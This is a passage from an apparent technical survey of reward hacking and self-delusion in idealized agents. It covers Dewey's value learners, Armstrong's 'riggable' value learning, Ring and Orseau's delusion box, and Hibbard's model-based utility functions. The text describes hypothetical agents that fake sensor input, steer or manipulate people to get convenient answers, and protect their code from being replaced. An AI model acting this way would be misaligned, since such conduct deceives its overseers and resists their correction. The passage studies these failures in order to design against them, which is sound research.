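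Tampering with the sensors is different because it changes the history itself. Taping a photograph of a clean office over the lens works just as the lens cap did and scores 20, against 13 for cleaning, even though the robot predicts the result accurately and evaluates it with its present *U*. The robot will leave the lens alone only if *U* also takes into account whether the sensors are reliable. For example, *U* might multiply the score for each clean image by the probability, given everything else in the history, that the camera was showing the real office. The photograph would then score close to 0.

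*a utility maximizing varient of aixi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that even a utility function over the whole history depends only on what the agent can see, so the agent would hack its input channel. This doesn't always follow, because the robot's record of taping a photograph to the lens is strong evidence that the later images are false. The evidence is weaker if the robot acts through other people. It might politely ask a technician to recalibrate the camera and then receive twenty images of a clean office. The technician may have cleaned the office while he was there, or he may have pointed the camera at a poster. Under Dewey's formula, whoever writes *U* has to work out which is more likely.

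An earlier version of Dewey's paper contains a short proof that for any agent *A*, however badly behaved, some observation-utility maximizer behaves the same way. Dewey defines *U* as 1 for a history in which every action is the one *A* would have taken, and 0 for any other history. An observation-utility maximizer with this *U* gets its best score by doing exactly what *A* does. If *A* seizes its reward channel or tapes photographs to its lens, the new agent will too. Dewey concluded that he could not show any characteristic behavior for the whole class, because the class contains every agent, including AIXI. Any safety in the design must therefore come from the particular *U*.

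### Learning the utility function

That leaves the designers having to write *U*, a task that a reward signal would have spared them. Dewey's main proposal, the value learner, tries to restore this convenience. A value learner starts out uncertain which utility function is right and treats its experience as evidence. It chooses

$$a_k \;=\; \arg\max_{a}\,\sum_{h_m} P_1(h_m \mid h_{k-1}a)\,\sum_{U} U(h_m)\,P_2(U \mid h_m)$$

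Here *P*₁ gives the probability of each history, as before, and *P*₂ gives the probability that a particular *U* is the right one, given that history. The designers now have to supply a set of candidate functions and a rule, *P*₂, for what counts as evidence about them, rather than write the correct function themselves.

*Value learners & wireheading*, another LessWrong post, illustrates the rule with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's home or workplace. To add some numbers, suppose each destination is equally likely to be the one the owner wants, and the right delivery is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If the drone guesses, its expected utility is 5. If it can phone the owner first, and doing so lowers the total by 1, its expected utility is 9, because it will deliver to whichever place the owner names. The value learner phones because the call helps it choose the right delivery,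 while a reward maximizer might phone too, but only because it expected a better rating.

The drone also gains nothing by editing its stored beliefs about what the owner wants. As *Value learners & wireheading* points out, the update to the utility function is an abstract process, and *P*₂ determines which actions and observations can change it. The edit would appear in the history as a change to a file, and under a sensible *P*₂ it would not count as evidence about what the owner wants.

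### Choosing whom to ask

Dewey also claimed that a value learner with a proper probability distribution cannot steer which utility function it ends up with. Ordinary probability partly supports this. If I think there is a 50 percent chance of rain and am about to read a forecast, the forecast may move me to 90 percent or to 10, but on average it must leave me at 50. If I could predict that it would raise my estimate, I should have raised it already. By the same reasoning, an agent could expect to learn what people want, but could not expect what it learns to favor the utility function it would find convenient.

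The reasoning holds only if the agent is learning a fact that its choice of question does not change. The designers of a value learner choose *P*₂, and Dewey's formula allows choices that break this condition. Suppose a robot looks after a garden for Ann, who wants vegetables, and Ben, who wants a lawn. Turning the whole plot into lawn scores 10 on the lawn function, and planting it all with vegetables scores 4 on the vegetable function. A half-finished plot scores half as much, and neither function gives any credit for the other's plants. The designers have written *P*₂ so that the first answer the robot gets counts as correct. The robot already knows what each person will say, so it asks Ben because it expects to score 10 that way and only 4 if it asks Ann.

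The robot learns nothing new from Ben's answer. The answer is useful only because, under *P*₂, it settles which utility function is correct, and the robot prefers it because a lawn happens to be assigned a higher number. The robot's final belief in the lawn function will be 100 percent if it asks Ben and 0 if it asks Ann, so no starting belief can equal the expected final belief for both choices. Dewey's claim is therefore false for this robot, even though the robot follows his formula exactly.

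Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, lists other ways an agent could get a convenient answer. It might ask when someone is tired, phrase the question ambiguously, or lead the person with carefully chosen examples. At the extreme, it might bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers it wants. The seizure argument applies again in that last case, with answers in place of rewards.

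Armstrong's main example is an agent that gives equal odds to two moral theories, one on which it should bake cakes and one on which it should kill people. A cake counts as 1 under the first theory, and a death counts as 1 under the second. The agent can produce one cake or three deaths, and it can ask which theory is right before it acts. If it judges its later actions by its present, divided values, it expects 1 from asking and 1.5 from killing three people without asking, so it doesn't ask. Its mistake is to count a cake at half value even after learning that baking is right. If it scores each future by the values it will have there, asking is worth half of 1 plus half of 3, which is 2, so it asks. Dewey's formula avoids the mistake because *P*₂ depends on the answer.

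But if the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake", even the corrected calculation gives 1 for asking and 1.5 for not asking. The agent keeps its divided values on purpose and kills three people. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, it would be eager to ask, and would give up some utility to make sure it got the answer. Armstrong blamed this on a gap between what the agent expects to believe and what it believes now, and proposed a rule to close it, which he called "conservation of expected ethics":

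$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(C(u)) \mid a\bigr] \;=\; P(C(u)) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ and every action } a$$

*C*(*u*) stands for the claim that *u* is the correct utility function. The rule allows an action to change the agent's confidence in *u*, as long as the expected change is zero. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" must already believe the answer is cake, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. The gardening robot breaks the rule because asking Ben moves its belief in the lawn function to 100 percent, whatever it was before.

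Armstrong found that the rule was still too weak. In the garden example, suppose the robot knows that one owner wants a lawn and the other wants vegetables, but not which is which. Whichever person it asks, it expects to end up with each function half the time, so both questions pass the test and it expects (10 + 4)/2 = 7 from either. But if it first looks at their bookshelves and finds lawn-care manuals on Ben's, it can ask Ben and get 10. Armstrong's stricter rule requires the balance to hold given any fact, including the fact that Ben wants a lawn. Given that fact, asking Ben leads to the lawn function and asking Ann to the vegetable function, so the robot fails. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that obeys the stricter rule, and suspected that the rule might be too strong to be useful.

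He also offered a cruder method that compensates the agent for accepting a change of values. Suppose the agent expects 6 from its present function *u* if nothing changes, and 2 from a new function *v* if it switches. The design adds 4 to its score when it switches, so the agent expects 6 either way and gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change. However, before the switch the agent will sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now, and it has no particular reason to keep the switching mechanism working.

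### Making the right answer a fact about the world

Armstrong criticized Dewey's formula for failing to distinguish worlds that look the same to the agent. For example, Ann may have sent a message asking for a lawn, or Ben may have sent it from her phone. The agent's history is identical in both cases, so *P*₂ has to treat them alike, even though Ann wants different things in each. Armstrong therefore made the correctness of a utility function depend on the world the agent is in, and used the history only as evidence about which world that is.

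Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg developed this idea in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020). They call a learning process riggable if the agent can change, by its choice of policy, which function it expects to end up with. They call it uninfluenceable if all the agent ever learns is facts about its environment, and those facts determine which function is right:

$$P(U \mid h) \;=\; \sum_{\mu} P(U \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

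Here μ is a possible environment, a full description of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. The agent's actions can reveal which μ it is in but can't change which one that is. The paper proves that a process of this form is never riggable, and that every unriggable process has this form if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

It also shows that an agent able to rig its own learning may choose something worse by the standards of every candidate function. In the garden, suppose again that the robot knows what both owners want and that Ann is at home, but that visiting Ben would leave time to finish only 60 percent of the plot. The robot expects 6 from visiting Ben and 4 from asking Ann. If it asks nobody, *P*₂ stays evenly divided and a full lawn is worth 5. So it visits Ben and lays 60 percent of a lawn, which scores 6 on the lawn function and 0 on the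 vegetable function. If it had stayed at home, it could have made four-fifths of the plot lawn and one-fifth vegetables, which both Ann and Ben would have preferred because it scores 8 on the lawn function and 0.8 on the vegetable function.

The robot stops doing this if the designers decide beforehand how the right function depends on the two people. They might give Ann's wishes and Ben's equal weight, whoever the robot talks to. The visit is then worth 3 and a full lawn at home is worth 5, so the robot stays at home. Forging a message from Ann doesn't help, because the message would not change what she wants. But the designers now have to specify what about Ann, in the robot's picture of the world, makes it true that she wants vegetables, and the robot has to be able to tell that apart from her saying so.

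## The delusion box, 2011

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau introduced the delusion box at the 2011 conference for which Dewey wrote his paper on what designers should use instead of reward. The box lets an agent make its own sensors report anything, and Ring and Orseau asked which goals would keep an agent with that ability engaged with the real world. They compared four agents that had the same planning rule and the same opportunity to deceive themselves, and differed only in what they were trying to maximize. In their analysis, three of the four deceive themselves, and two of those three have no reward signal.

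### An agent that can edit its inputs

Ring and Orseau began with a familiar problem in robotics. A designer who wants a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, but the robot soon learns to drive in circles because that earns the most reward. An agent in the real world will have much control over its immediate surroundings, including whatever carries information to it. Ring and Orseau therefore thought it likely that an intelligent agent would find a shortcut by altering its own inputs.

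Their model splits the environment in two. The inner environment contains the world the agent is supposed to deal with, and at each step it produces an observation *oᵉ*. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. It is a function *d* that turns one observation into another, and the agent writes the program for it. Every action therefore has two parts:

$$a_t=\langle d_t,\;a^e_t\rangle,\qquad o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

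Here *aᵉ* is the part the inner environment responds to, such as a motor command, and *dₜ* is the program the box runs at step *t*. At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged. The cleaning robot from the first section could send the command "mop" together with a program that swaps each camera image for a picture of a spotless floor, or leave the image alone and change only the reward.

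The box makes cheating easier than it would be in practice. A program takes effect at once, uses no time and can produce any observation. Ring and Orseau also assumed that the inner environment can't read the program, so nobody in the office could find out directly what the robot had done to its inputs. But the agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, and having to learn this from experience makes cheating harder.

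### Four things to maximize

All four agents follow the planning rule from the first section. They differ in the utility *u* of a history that ends at step *k* and in the weight *w* that an agent planning at step *t* gives that utility.

| Agent | Utility at step *k* | Weight of step *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward *rₖ*, between 0 and 1 | 1 for steps up to *m* ahead, then 0 |
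| Goal-seeking | 1 if the observations reach the goal at this step, otherwise 0 | 2^(*t*−*k*), so each step counts half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted this observation correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 for steps up to *m* ahead, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*) | 1 for the step exactly *m* ahead, otherwise 0 |

The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, and the halving weights favor reaching it early. For the knowledge-seeking agent, ρ(*h*) is the total prior weight of all the environments that still fit the history. This total falls as the agent rules out environments, so the minus sign makes it seek observations that rule out as much as possible. The agent is scored only on how much it knows at one future date, not on how quickly it learns before then.

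Ring and Orseau also defined an informed version of each agent, which plans with full knowledge of the true environment. They expected each learning agent to behave more like its informed version as it gained experience. Several of their arguments cover only the informed versions.

### How sure a reward maximizer has to be

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Statement 1 is that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box. The agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the highest possible value, so the only doubt is whether the box exists.

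Let *P*(DB) be the probability the agent assigns to the existence of the box, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects from honest behavior if there is one. If the agent tries the box, it gets a reward of 1 at every step as long as the box exists. If it behaves honestly, it gets *r̄* in a world with a box, and in a world without one it can't get more than 1. Measured per step, the two values satisfy

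$$v_{\text{box}} \;>\; P(DB),\qquad v_{\text{honest}} \;<\; P(DB)\,\bar r \;+\; 1-P(DB)$$

The agent must therefore prefer the box by the time *P*(DB) exceeds *P*(DB) *r̄* + 1 − *P*(DB), which rearranges to

$$P(DB) \;>\; \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns a reward of 0.6, the agent uses the box once it is 71 percent sure that the box exists. If the reward is 0.9, it has to be 91 percent sure. A higher reward for honest work raises the threshold, but the threshold reaches 100 percent only if honest work earns a perfect reward at every step.

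These figures are upper limits because they assume that a failed attempt yields no reward and that honest work would yield a perfect reward in any world without a box. Both assumptions favor honest work. If honest work yields a reward of 0.6 whether or not the box exists, the agent switches at 60 percent. The inequality in the previous section gives the same answer when the preparations take no time.

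A better world model wouldn't prevent this. Hibbard observed that the argument doesn't depend on how the agent calculates its probabilities, so it applies to other reward-maximizing planners as well as AIXI. Requiring the agent to prove that each change to itself was an improvement wouldn't help either. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-improving program, looks for such a proof before it rewrites itself. Ring and Orseau wrote in a footnote that it would use the box too, presumably because using the box does raise the utility that the proof is about.

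A larger gap in the argument is its assumption that the agent has already explored enough to make *P*(DB) as high as necessary. Even an ideal planner may never explore that much. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis in which Aslanides built small working versions of several such agents, includes one that starts out believing that the squares around it are probably traps. It would lose 5 points a step forever in a trap but only 1 a step by waiting, so it sits in the corner for the whole simulation, even though the maze has no traps. If a delusion box had stood two squares away, this agent would never have found it. Statement 1 is best read as a claim about what a reward maximizer does after it has learned about the box, not about how likely it is to learn.

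Aslanides also built something very like the box. In another simulated maze, a dispenser gives 100 points at a time, but one square lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches for the dispenser until the special square comes within that range, then heads straight for the square. Afterwards it has no reason to prefer one action over another. This is the behavior that Statement 1 predicts, demonstrated in a working program. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent would discover such a square by itself. This agent headed there before its first visit, so its model must already have included the square's effect.

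### A goal without a reward

The goal-seeking agent tests whether it is enough to get rid of the reward. Its designers write the goal into the agent, and no number arrives from outside. But the function that recognizes the goal takes only observations as its input:

$$u(h)=g(o_1,\dots,o_{|h|})$$

Statement 2 is that this agent will use the box too. Let *o*⁺ be the shortest run of observations that would satisfy the goal from now on, and |*o*⁺| its length. Let *l* be the number of steps the agent needs to get there honestly. Since each step of delay halves the value of success, faking is worth more than *P*(DB) · 2^(−|*o*⁺|), and honest work is worth less than 2^(−*l*). The agent therefore uses the box by the time

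$$P(DB) \;>\; 2^{\,|o^+|-l}$$

Suppose the cleaning robot's goal is to see three clean images in a row, and achieving this by tidying the office takes ten steps. With a working box, the robot could fake the images in three steps, for a value of 2⁻³, or 0.125. Tidying has a value of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. The threshold probability for trying the box is therefore 2⁻⁷, a little under 0.8 percent, so a robot that believed there was a 1-in-100 chance that the box existed would try it.

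Most of the difference between 0.8 percent and the reward maximizer's 71 percent arises because the value halves with each step of delay. If each step reduced the value by only 1 percent, the threshold in the same example would be 0.99⁷, or about 93 percent. A patient goal-seeker therefore needs much more evidence before it fakes anything. But if it values speed at all and faking is faster, some level of confidence short of certainty will be enough for it to fake.

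Statement 2 matters more for the history of value design than Statement 1, which formalized what Hutter and Yudkowsky had already argued. Moving the score from an outside signal into the agent's own design doesn't prevent self-deception if the score still depends only on what the agent observes. Dewey's utility functions can also depend on the agent's actions, including the program for the box, but then the designer must again list exceptions.

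### Prediction and knowledge

The last two agents have goals that sound more scientific. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. According to Statement 3, it will also use the box.

The argument relies on a result about Solomonoff's method of prediction. If a program *q* generates the observations, the predictor makes about −log₂ ρ(*q*) mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of the weight on environments that had fit the history. With AIXI's weights, the predictor makes about 1,000 mistakes in a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe. The agent can learn that there is a box much sooner, because many possible worlds contain one. If their combined weight is 2⁻²⁰, it learns this after about twenty mistakes. It can then program the box to produce an endless row of zeros and never make another mistake, instead of making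 several hundred more while it learns how the real world works.

Ring and Orseau described the knowledge-seeking agent as in many ways the reverse of this. An endless row of zeros is worthless to it, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Suppose eight environments are still possible, all equally likely and all containing a box. Four predict that the agent will see a red room if it opens a door, and four predict a blue one, so opening the door rules out half. Two more equally informative observations leave a single environment, and ρ(*h*) falls to an eighth of its original value. If the agent instead programs the box to show red, all eight environments predict red, so all eight remain possible however often it repeats this.

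In general, no program the agent sends to the box can reduce ρ(*h*) below the total weight of the environments that contain a box. Observations of the inner environment can reduce it much further, towards the weight of the one true environment. According to Statement 4, the agent therefore "will not consistently use the delusion box". It may still try the box a few times to learn what it does.

Orseau explained the idea less formally in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. He said an agent can't introduce new knowledge into its own environment because it already knows what it would be introducing. He thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial thing to maximize that an agent cannot fake. He also warned against confusing knowledge with the ability to predict everything. An agent whose goal was to predict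 all its possible futures could make its predictions perfect by jumping into a trap where nothing ever changed again.

Statement 4 has less support than the other three. Statements 1 to 3 concern agents that learn, but the argument for Statement 4 covers only the informed version of the knowledge-seeker, which already knows the true environment and still collects the observations that would teach the most to an agent without that knowledge. Ring and Orseau said only that they expected the learning version to behave similarly.

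### The detuned television

The argument also depends on the box producing nothing random. If its program could flip coins, each flip would halve ρ(*h*), and the utility function would count that as progress. After ten flips, ρ(*h*) would be 1,024 times smaller, although the agent would have learned nothing more about its environment. Any other source of noise would have the same effect, even without the box. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau developed the agent further and proved that it explores its world optimally in the long run. But two years later he told MIRI that the design worked only in deterministic worlds. In other worlds, the agent might watch television static forever, and he agreed that this could well be called self-delusion.

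Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired the design by changing what counts as knowledge. The older agent looks for observations that it can't predict. The new one looks for observations that will change its beliefs about which environment it is in. Before it acts, it calculates how much it expects to learn:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{information gain}] \;=\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

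Here ν is a possible environment and *w*_ν is the probability the agent gives it. The mixture ξ is the agent's overall prediction, an average of the environments' predictions weighted by those probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far ν's predictions are from ξ's.

Suppose the agent thinks two environments are equally likely. It can open a door, which leads to a red room in the first environment and a blue room in the second, or it can watch a screen that shows one of 256 patterns at random in either environment. The screen is harder to predict, with 8 bits of uncertainty against 1 for the door, so an agent that seeks unpredictable observations watches the screen. But the predictions for the screen are the same in both environments, so the divergence between them is zero, and so is the expected information gain. Opening the door gives the agent 1 bit of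 information, because it reveals which environment the agent is in.

By the same calculation, a delusion box full of coin flips has no value to the new agent once the agent knows how the box works. Orseau and his co-authors also showed that their agent avoids inescapable traps and learns to predict the results of actions it never takes.

The older definition works in some cases. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two kinds of knowledge-seeking coincide if every possible environment is deterministic, which was the case Ring and Orseau's argument needed. Even then, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the agent may fail to seek knowledge when its hypotheses leave some probability unassigned, as happens with programs that stop producing observations.

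Aslanides compared the designs in *AIXIjs*. When he placed a source of random observations next to the starting square, two agents of the older kind stopped exploring and watched it, while the newer agent explored as usual. In a maze without the random source, the newer agent visited an average of 98.8 percent of the reachable squares over 50 runs of 200 steps, compared with 86.9 and 72.7 percent for the older agents.

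When Aslanides gave the agents a different world model, the two older knowledge-seekers collected more reward than an agent that was trying to maximize reward. The dispenser in this maze gave reward at random, three times in four, so it was the only source of noise as well as the only source of reward, and the knowledge-seekers stayed beside it. This explains why they did well but not why the reward maximizer did poorly. Aslanides couldn't explain that and did not rule out a bug, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

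### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far, using the box has posed no risk to the four agents, because nothing could harm them. The usual mathematics can represent some accidents. As Orseau pointed out to MIRI, an agent can predict that an anvil will land on its body and that it will then receive no more observations. But the usual mathematics leaves out changes to the process that chooses the agent's actions, and a real agent is exposed to such changes because its program is on a computer that other people can access.

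In a companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring had already let an agent rewrite its own program while the environment could only read it. An agent could then change itself so badly that it could no longer pursue its utility function, and they called such agents mortal. In the second half of the delusion-box paper, they let the environment write to the program too. Each action now has three parts: the program for the box, the ordinary action and the code the agent proposes to run next. The environment returns an observation and the code that will actually run, which may differ from what the agent proposed.

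The planning rule has to change as well. In its original form, the agent assumes that it will go on choosing the best action at every later step. An agent that might wake up with different code can't assume this, so it has to predict what the new code would do:

$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t(h',c(h'))\,\bigr],\qquad h'=hao$$

Here *c* is the code that the environment returns as part of the observation *o*, and *c*(*h*′) is the action that this code would choose. The utility *u* is still the original one, even at steps where another program chooses the action. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt and colleagues later concluded that the possibility of self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function, as this one does.

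An infinitely fast computer outside the world still runs the agent's code. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removed this idealization by having the environment compute the agent.

### The reward maximizer as a survivor

For comparison, Ring and Orseau defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. It has the same horizon as the reinforcement learner. According to their Statement 6, a reward maximizer with a delusion box has the same best policy as the survival agent under certain conditions.

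The first condition is that the environment can replace the agent's code with only one other program, which Ring and Orseau called the simpleton. The simpleton repeats the same action forever and sets the box to output 0, so the reward is 0 from then on. The second condition is that the agent can falsify its reward without losing any other information. It still sees the true state of affairs, including the reward it would have received without the falsification, alongside the false reward of 1. The statement also covers only the informed version of the agent.

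As long as its code is intact, the reward maximizer uses the box to set its reward to 1 at every step. Once the simpleton has taken over, its reward is 0. Its total reward is therefore the number of steps it survives, which is also what the survival agent maximizes.

Suppose the cleaning robot plans 100 steps ahead. At each step, the risk that somebody will replace its code is 5 percent on the office floor and 0.1 percent in a locked cupboard. Without a delusion box, it would get nothing in the cupboard, while on the office floor it could expect about 11 points from cleaning, at 0.6 a step, before its code was replaced. With a box, it can expect about 19 points on the office floor and 95 in the cupboard. Neither of these totals depends on how well it cleans, so the box removes its only reason to leave the cupboard.

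The comparison depends heavily on the simpleton. If somebody could instead replace the agent's code with a tiny program that only told the box to output 1, a reward maximizer would have no reason to resist, since the rewards would keep coming, while a survival agent would resist as hard as it could because its code would be gone. A reward maximizer protects its code only if losing it would interrupt the flow of reward. Ring and Orseau thought that their special case had a more general meaning, and they were probably right for the most likely threats, because people who interfere with a machine's program usually want to switch the machine off or put it back to work, and either would stop the rewards.

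The result also requires death to be the worst outcome. Here rewards run from 0 to 1, and the simpleton gets 0. Wyeth and Hutter mention later work on AIXI in which death is a permanent reward of zero and agents whose rewards are all negative become suicidal.

A survival agent may be bad at surviving because it stops exploring too early (Statement 5). Ring and Orseau imagined a world in which one action deletes the agent's code for a single step and then restores it. Once the agent assigns a high enough probability to this, it never tries the action again. If the action later became harmless, or even necessary for the agent's safety, the agent would not find out.

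### Agents that blind themselves

Unlike the reward maximizer, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can't see what is coming while the delusion box is running. Ring and Orseau thought this resembled human drug use more closely than the reward maximizer's behavior did.

They expected the goal-seeker either to make itself safe and then use the box, or to leave the box alone and pursue its goal in the real world unless that looked too dangerous. It might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Its behavior depends largely on the goal. A robot that needs only three faked images has to stay safe for just three steps, so it has little reason to barricade itself in.

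The prediction-seeker has no such end point, since it gains from every further correct prediction. To stay alive it needs to know what is happening around it, but it might fail to predict real observations. Ring and Orseau called this a cruel dilemma and suspected that the agent would find the box quite appealing.

The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, because a simpleton would make poor choices about what to investigate. But survival isn't enough for it, which Ring and Orseau showed using a simpler, related agent that scores a point whenever an observation surprises it. Once the simpleton replaces this agent, every observation is predictable and the agent scores nothing, so it has to survive to score, but it can also survive for a thousand steps in an empty room without scoring. Ring and Orseau therefore concluded, in Statement 7, that the knowledge-seeking agent cannot be reduced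 to a survival agent, though they expected the threat of death to make it more timid.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. The drawback of this remedy for self-delusion is that the agent values only knowledge. If put in charge of an office, it would look behind the door to find out whether there was a mess, but it would have no reason to clean it up. Hibbard objected that such agents have "very specialized" utility functions, and he wanted a way to avoid self-delusion that would also work for machines built for other purposes.

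## Utility computed from a learned world model, 2011 to 2012

Hibbard found a way to avoid self-delusion by thinking about how people judge things they can't currently see. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. Because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. He is judging the dogs in his mental model of the house, which he built from his observations. When he watches a film, he updates his model of a fictional world without changing his beliefs about the real one.

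Hibbard turned this into an agent design in *Model-based Utility Functions*, which he circulated in November 2011 and published in May 2012 after extensive revisions. The agent infers a model of its environment from its history and computes utility from the state of that model.

### From a history to a score

The agent first looks for the most probable explanation of its history *h*:

$$\lambda(h) \;=\; \arg\max_{q\in Q}\,\rho(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

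*Q* is a set of candidate programs, and ρ(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* produces the observations in *h* given the actions in *h*. The prior ρ(*q*) is 2^(−|*q*|), as in AIXI. AIXI averages over every program that fits its history, but Hibbard's agent uses only the one it selects, so it has a single set of internal variables in which to look for whatever its designers care about. The programs can include randomness, so one program can model a partly random world.

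Each extra bit halves a program's prior, so a program that is n bits longer than another ends up with more weight only if it makes the history more than 2^n times as likely. This helps with the problem from the first section, where a cleaning robot would fit its lens cap if it had learned that black images mean clean floors. Suppose the robot tries the cap several times in training and sees the same four messes in the same places each time it takes the cap off. A model in which the cap blocks the view explains this, but a model in which the cap cleans the floor needs another rule to put the messes back. If that rule takes 12 bits, the second model starts with 4,096 times less weight. It predicts the images no better, so the robot adopts the model in which the messes stay on the floor.

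Next, the agent has to find the thing its utility function is about. The designers can't name a variable in a model the agent hasn't learned yet, so they write a specification, a description for the agent to match to some structure in the model. One of Hibbard's examples is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent would have to find both John Smith and his health in its model, and Hibbard did not give a procedure for anything that complicated.

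Finally, the agent averages over what it doesn't know. It can't see the model's internal states directly, so it weights each possible history *z* of those states by its probability:

$$u(h) \;=\; \sum_{z}\rho_q(z\mid h)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here *q* is the model the agent has chosen, and *u_q* is the utility function after matching. If the score depends on a single true-or-false variable, the sum has only two terms. The agent can use the result as the *u* in the ordinary planning rule.

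Unlike AIXI, this design can in principle be made to run. Hibbard suggested restricting the search to a finite set of programs, for instance those whose length in bits is at most the number of steps in the history, and accepting a good model instead of the best one. He acknowledged that the available learning algorithms still needed too much computing power for real-world agents.

### Before the agent has a model

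At its first step the agent has no model, so it can't use the utility function its designers want. Until some step *M* it follows a training function, which might direct it to run a learning algorithm or might be the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. After step *M* it switches to the mature, model-based function. Hibbard thought many real agents should keep learning after that, using a mixture of the two functions. An early draft of the paper adds that the designers need to specify a default in case the agent finds no match, and compares such an agent to a young child who cannot recognize a mother.

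The difficulty of matching depends on how much the designers know in advance. When engineers write the model themselves, as they did for Google's self-driving car, they can define the goal directly in terms of the model's variables. When the agent must learn its model but the designers know roughly what its world contains, they can write a specification with some confidence. Hibbard expected this to be the usual situation for agents in the physical world. If the designers know nothing about the environment, they have no reason to expect any specification to match, and Hibbard accepted that his approach would not work in that case.

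### Matching a variable the agent can't see

Hibbard's first example is small enough to calculate by hand. The environment has three variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each of which is either 1 (true) or 0 (false). They change as follows:

$$s_t=r_{t-1}\oplus v_{t-1}\;\;\text{(flipped with probability 0.01)},\qquad r_t=s_{t-1},\qquad v_t=r_{t-1}$$

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The agent has two observations, *o* and *p*, which normally show *s* and *v*. It never sees *r*.

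Each action has four parts, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Setting *b* to 1 turns on a simple delusion box, which replaces the real observations with *c* and *d*, values the agent can choose freely. Part *a* is the agent's guess at the environment variable that neither *o* nor *p* shows. The specification refers to that variable, and the agent scores 1 at each step if *a* equals it and 0 otherwise.

Without random flips, the environment usually repeats a cycle of seven states:

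| Step | *s*, seen as *o* | *r*, unseen | *v*, seen as *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If all three variables happen to be 0, they stay at 0 until the next flip.

The agent has to work out from *o* and *p* that a third variable exists. It sees 1 and 0 at both step 1 and step 4, but different pairs follow, so the current pair isn't enough to predict the next one. Two true-or-false variables have four combinations, so a cycle of seven states needs at least three. The agent also experiments with the box during training. When it turns the box off after a few steps, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway, so something other than the two observations must have stored the position in the cycle.

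The rules for the cycle consist of one operation with two inputs and two rules that copy a variable. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried all 1,458 combinations of this kind, including the possible starting values of *r*. Only two reproduced the cycle, and they differed only in the order of the inputs to ⊕. The agent could still learn a false rule connecting the random flips to *a* if, for example, the flips happened to occur mostly when it set *a* to 1. Hibbard argued that this becomes very unlikely with a long enough training period.

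Once the mature utility function takes over, the agent has to decide whether to use the box. If it leaves the box off, the *s* it saw at the last step is the *r* it has to match now, so it scores 1 every time. (*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* puts its accuracy at 0.99, but the equations give 1, because any flip happens before the agent sees *s*.)

With the box on, the agent has to calculate the cycle forward from its last real observation, and it can't see any flips that happen in the meantime. Suppose its estimate of *r* depends on *k* of the chances for a flip that it has missed. The estimate is right if an even number of those flips occurred, because two flips cancel out. At the start, the agent is certain, so the difference between its probabilities of being right and wrong is 1. Each independent chance of a flip multiplies this difference by 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98, and so

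$$P(\text{right}) \;=\; \frac{1+0.98^{k}}{2}$$

Not every chance matters to every estimate, since a single flip changes only four of every seven later values of *s*. The number *k* therefore grows by about four for every seven steps that the agent spends blind:

| Step since turning on the box | *k* | Probability of matching *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 18 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 88 | 50 | 0.68 |
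| 351 | 200 | 0.51 |

Over 100 blind steps, the agent can expect a total score of about 80, compared with 100 if it keeps looking. Even a single blind step lowers its expected score by 0.01, because it misses the *s* that it will need to match on the next step. Using the box to fill its observations with 1s would not raise its score, because the score depends on *r* and the agent knows that it wrote the 1s itself. It therefore leaves the box off.

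### Predicting a variable the agent can see

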